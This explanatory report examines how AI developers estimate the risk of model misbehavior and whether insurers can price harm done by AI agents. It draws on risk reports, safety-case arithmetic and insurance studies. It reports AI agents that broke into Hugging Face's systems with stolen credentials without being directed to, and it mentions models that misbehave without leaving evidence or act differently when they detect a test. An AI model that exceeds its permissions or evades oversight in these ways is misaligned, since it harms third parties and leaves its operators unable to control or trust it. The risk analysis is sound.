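Anthropic's own arguments pointed to "very low", and it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. This is sensible, but numbers would show how much the uncertainty matters. Suppose "very low" means a chance of 1 in 10,000. If there is a 10% chance that the arguments are wrong and that the risk is really 1 in 100, the overall risk is

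0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

That is about 1 in 900, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the arguments are wrong. A developer in this position should spend its time checking the arguments instead of refining the 1 in 10,000 estimate.

### Thresholds, capabilities and worst cases

Supporters of numerical estimates want limits on risk that a regulator can enforce. Murray and colleagues point out that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for a system's capabilities, which are only the source of the risk. They prefer to compare AI with aviation, where US rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They intend their method to cover loss of control over AI systems as well as misuse, but have so far tested it extensively only on cyberattacks.

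Engineers relying on testing alone would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to show that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours. They can instead multiply the failure rates of separate parts. If three independent backups each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, all three will fail together about once in a billion flights. Three copies of the same AI model checking one another would not be independent, so multiplying their failure rates could greatly understate the risk.

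Numerical estimates could also help with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a case needs ten claims to be true, and each is 99% likely and independent of the rest, the whole case is about 90% likely to hold. For the whole case to be 99.9% likely to hold, each claim would have to be 99.99% likely. Murray and colleagues note that simple methods for combining such claims often rely on doubtful assumptions of independence.

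Anthropic's August report has a dependence of this kind. It acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if Anthropic's models could misbehave without leaving evidence. This matters most where one claim is meant to back up another. For example, two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time let through 1% of acts if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

Jackson and colleagues explain that the older engineering methods fit AI poorly because they assume analysts can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. A general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings, reaches decisions in ways that are hard to inspect, and can fail without its output looking wrong. The blogger similarly complains that a developer that has prepared for the eight routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's report has shown little about how it would cope with one that isn't listed.

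One compromise is to use broad numerical bands, as in a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues that Murray and colleagues describe. Its likelihood levels have defined odds and span orders of magnitude, so readers would at least know how far apart "very low" and "low" are. Another tradition, which Jackson and colleagues trace to the bans on chemical weapons and landmines, treats some risks as intolerable and prohibits them. A prohibition avoids arguments about acceptable rates, but a regulator still has to decide how much evidence of danger triggers it.

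An argument from capability needs no estimate of propensity, because if a system cannot carry out a harmful act, it doesn't matter how often it would try. The argument is strong, but it weakens as systems improve. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in capability.

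In a worst-case argument, the developer instead assumes a propensity of 100% and checks whether the safeguards would be good enough. Suppose a developer with 1,000 opportunities a year will accept at most one loss event every ten years. If it assumes the system always breaks the rule, its safeguards can fail no more than once in 10,000 violations. If it relies on an estimated propensity of 2%, they can fail once in 200. Relying on the estimate therefore allows safeguards that are 50 times weaker. But there may be a 1 in 50 chance that the deployed version always breaks the rule, in which case the weaker safeguards would let through five loss events in a year.

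For common and minor misbehavior, a developer can check its estimate against thousands of cases, and mistakes are fairly easy to correct. A measured rate is more useful there than a worst-case assumption, which would make almost any system look unacceptable. For an act that could do irreversible harm, the worst-case calculation is the safer basis for choosing safeguards, because the developer might discover an error in the estimated propensity only after the harm. The developer still has to estimate how often the safeguards fail, and tests of safeguards can also differ from real use.

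## Will insurers price harm done by AI agents?

An insurer needs some estimate of how often AI agents will cause losses that it has to cover. A developer can design its safeguards for the worst case, but an insurer that assumed the worst about every customer could not offer an affordable premium. Most insurers have not yet said whether they would cover such losses.

Sasha Romanosky, who led the study of early cyber insurance filings, and Celine Robinson examined this market for the research organization RAND in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026). As Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reports, they read insurers' filings with US state regulators, databases of AI incidents, federal lawsuit records and state laws. They found three groups of insurers, though one insurer can belong to different groups for different kinds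 of policy:

- *Insurers that exclude AI losses.* Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard wording to liability policies that excludes injury and damage from generative AI. Berkley, a US insurer, filed a much broader exclusion for specialty policies, which extends even to staff training and public statements about AI.
- *Insurers that cover them.* Munich Re covers losses from invented facts, bias and poor performance, among other things. Specialists such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sell separate AI policies.
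- *Insurers that take no position.* This is the largest group. Their policies neither include nor exclude AI losses, so a customer may have cover but is more likely to have to fight for it.

Romanosky and Robinson consider AI risk hard to price, but their central finding is that the third group is silent. They identified that group by elimination and have no data on how many insurers have adopted the standard exclusions.

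According to one source, no insurer had yet filed a standalone AI policy with state regulators. Filings for a cyber policy showed that its premium was based on a 0.20% frequency. Without similar filings for AI policies, outsiders can't look up what frequency, if any, insurers use for harm by AI agents.

### Claims under other names

In theory, insurers could learn from their claims how often AI agents cause harm. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the business insurer Allianz Commercial that explains why this is difficult. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, but AI isn't among the top 20 causes of loss in claims data.

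Part of the reason is that insurers record many AI losses as cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' claims (the last kind covers lawsuits against a company's managers). Most insurers are not set up to track AI's role in a loss. Employees also use AI tools without approval, which leaves little evidence for an investigator. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large "grey area" in which AI probably contributed to a loss but nobody can prove it.

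Even with perfect records, insurers would have to decide which losses count as harm by AI agents. Allianz handled a claim from a retailer whose supply-chain platform failed. AI did not cause the failure, but the retailer relied on AI for forecasting and warehouse work, and switching to paper made the loss worse. Allianz classes this as an "AI-dependency loss". It has separate categories for losses that AI causes directly, attacks by people who use AI, and wider problems such as lawsuits over exaggerated claims about AI. Only the rate of losses that AI causes directly would be close to a rate of harm by AI agents.

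The denominator is uncertain too. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies and records 20 AI claims in a year, a rate of 0.2%. If it filed another 60 AI claims under other labels, the true rate is 0.8%. If only 2,000 of its customers use AI agents and all 80 claims came from them, their rate is 4%, or 20 times the first figure. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or what they use them for, so the insurer may be unable to make this last correction.

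Insurers may also learn more from how much customers use AI than from how many customers there are. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues estimate that AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. They want premiums to reflect how much a customer uses AI, but warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

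Public records give insurers little data on harm done by AI agents. In the databases that Romanosky and Robinson examined, 599 of 713 generative AI incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes, and 150 of 249 lawsuits concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Sellers (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies that use AI but don't develop it barely appear in such data. If an insurer calculated a rate by dividing these incidents by the number of companies, it would mostly be measuring something other than harm by agents.

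### What the new policies pay for

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 ways AI can lead to a loss. The table shows four of the products, with some details from Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*.

| Product | What it pays for | Published terms |
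|---|---|---|
| AIUC liability policy | Claims against a company over failures of its AI agents | $50 million of cover, which depends on an audit against a standard called AIUC-1 |
| Armilla liability policy | Claims over AI errors, such as invented facts | Up to $25 million; requires ongoing assessments of the model's quality |
| Munich Re's aiSure | What a company owes its own customers if its AI performs worse than it guaranteed | On sale since 2018 |
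| Testudo liability policy | Lawsuits over generative AI, including copyright and bodily injury claims | Applies only to claims made during the policy period |

Judging by its public materials, AIUC appears to cover 44 of the 55 threats, more than any other seller. But Leung and colleagues had to rely mostly on what sellers advertise, and they treat their count as an upper limit on what the contracts cover.

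The audits and assessments improve on the early cyber questionnaires because an insurer can test a customer's AI system before quoting a price. Trout and colleagues would also use test scores in place of missing claims data, then adjust the price for the system's safeguards and the industry. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly proposes estimating losses from an agent's observed behavior, where a company uses it, and what the company's customers could lose.

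Test scores can help an insurer judge which of two customers is riskier. They are less reliable for setting the price, because they can change greatly with the wording of an instruction or whether a model classifies the situation as a test.

### Would a policy pay for a break-in nobody ordered?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, giving insurers a real case to consider. William Altman of CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, said the AI models had combined stolen credentials and unknown software flaws "without anyone directing them" (Wells 2026, *Agentic autonomous AI attacks unlikely to play out well, warns CyberCube*).

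The victim might have trouble claiming on its own cyber policy. Rosanes writes in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that most current policies require either an unauthorized human intruder or malicious code that a human deployed. An agent that logs in with stolen credentials may not fit either description. But Rosanes quotes no policy wording, and a policy that simply covers "unauthorized access" might well pay.

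The company that ran the agent may not be covered for the harm it caused. Standard cyber policies commonly cover attacks by criminals who use AI, but Rosanes explains that they often exclude or fail to address harm that a customer's own AI tools cause to others. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has disclosed a claim, so it is not yet known how insurers would treat one from either company.

A policy written for AI might not settle it either. In *When AI goes off-script*, the insurance lawyers at Browne Jacobson stress that the agent did not malfunction, but broke out because that was the most efficient way to achieve its goal. A performance guarantee might not pay for this, because the agent was performing its task well. Cover for an "agent failure" is more likely to pay, provided the contract defines failure to include exceeding permissions.

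Liability insurers also usually refuse to pay for harm that a customer intended. This exclusion should not automatically apply to an agent's choices, because the intention that matters is normally the customer's. Insurers have long covered employers against theft by staff, even though the staff act deliberately. But if a company keeps using an agent after seeing it break into systems, an insurer could argue that the company expected the harm. The insurer might also use the developer's published rates of misbehavior in tests as evidence against the company's claim.

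The new AI exclusions are a more direct obstacle. Berkley's wording excludes any loss from the use of AI, so anyone's intent probably doesn't matter. The standard wording for liability policies is narrower, but Leung and colleagues warn that the phrase "arising out of" generative AI could extend it to many more losses than its publishers have described.

Browne Jacobson suggests that insurers ask whether a named person is responsible for each autonomous system, what limits its access, and whether the company has written down what it must not do. These are sensible questions about the company's controls, but the answers don't show how often the agent will attempt something those controls are meant to prevent.

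### A thousand customers, one model

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms that all use the same AI model. Each firm has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year, so the insurer expects an average of 10 losses, or $10 million. What it needs to hold in reserve depends on whether the losses share a cause:

| Cause of the losses | A typical year | A bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each firm | About 10 losses | More than 20 losses, less than once in 500 years |
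| One flaw in the shared model | No losses | 1,000 losses, once in 100 years |
| Nine-tenths separate, one-tenth shared | About 9 losses | 1,000 losses, once in 1,000 years |

The third row is probably closest to reality. In most years, the insurer would estimate a rate of 0.9% from its records, which is nearly correct, but those records would contain no sign of the $1 billion year that could bankrupt it.

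Insurers call this problem *accumulation*. It also exists in cyber insurance, but Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. Spreading the 1,000 firms evenly among three models would reduce the largest loss to about 333 firms, though such a loss would happen about three times as often. The models may also have flaws in common.

A shared loss can happen without a technical failure. Romanosky and Robinson describe a "legal shock", in which a court ruling suddenly makes many companies liable for something they have all been doing.

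Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model suppliers, because they consider these losses uninsurable for now. This protects the insurer but could remove much of the cover that a customer wants. If training has made a model willing to break into systems when a task is impossible, the resulting break-in is arguably the supplier's failure. The customer's own instructions and permissions may also have contributed, and it would take good logs to tell how much. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers this kind of shared failure across the market.

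### Useful rates or more exclusions?

The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies cover some of this liability without mentioning AI. They expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, which also started very small and is now a $16.6 billion market in the United States.

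Trout and colleagues write that insurers priced nuclear accidents accurately by the 1970s, despite having very little data. Malpractice insurers and anesthesiologists pooled their claims records to find safer practices, and anesthesia deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues believe companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

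AIUC led this work and sells this kind of insurance, so it has a financial interest in the conclusion. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry consider its warnings about unpriced risk overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

Pessimists expect insurers to exclude what they can't price. CSIS, a Washington research institute, calls the current trend "regulating by withdrawal" and cites an assessment that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability and strains five more. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports growing interest in the standard exclusions. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh has warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies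 Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

Rapid progress in AI agents supports those who doubt that insurers will price this harm. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, agents can handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy as at the start, so last year's claims would come from much less capable systems.

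I think each prediction could come true for a different kind of loss. Air Canada had to honor a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. Mistakes like this are common enough for an insurer to count, and usually small enough for it to survive a wrong estimate. Break-ins that an AI agent commits without being told to are much harder to price. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 customers a year, an insurer with 10,000 customers would expect one claim a year. Its customers would have replaced their models several times before it had enough claims to check the rate.

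Abraham and Sharkey could also be right about the market even if insurers never learn that rate. Cyber insurance grew while insurers copied each other's prices and capped payouts, and AI insurers can do the same.

Insurers would need better records to estimate rates more accurately. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of incidents, technical reports after major claims, and usage data from the companies that supply the models. The first two would help insurers count losses, and the usage data would let them turn those counts into rates. But each insurer has a reason to keep its claims data private, because in a new market that data can let it sell policies its rivals don't know how to price.
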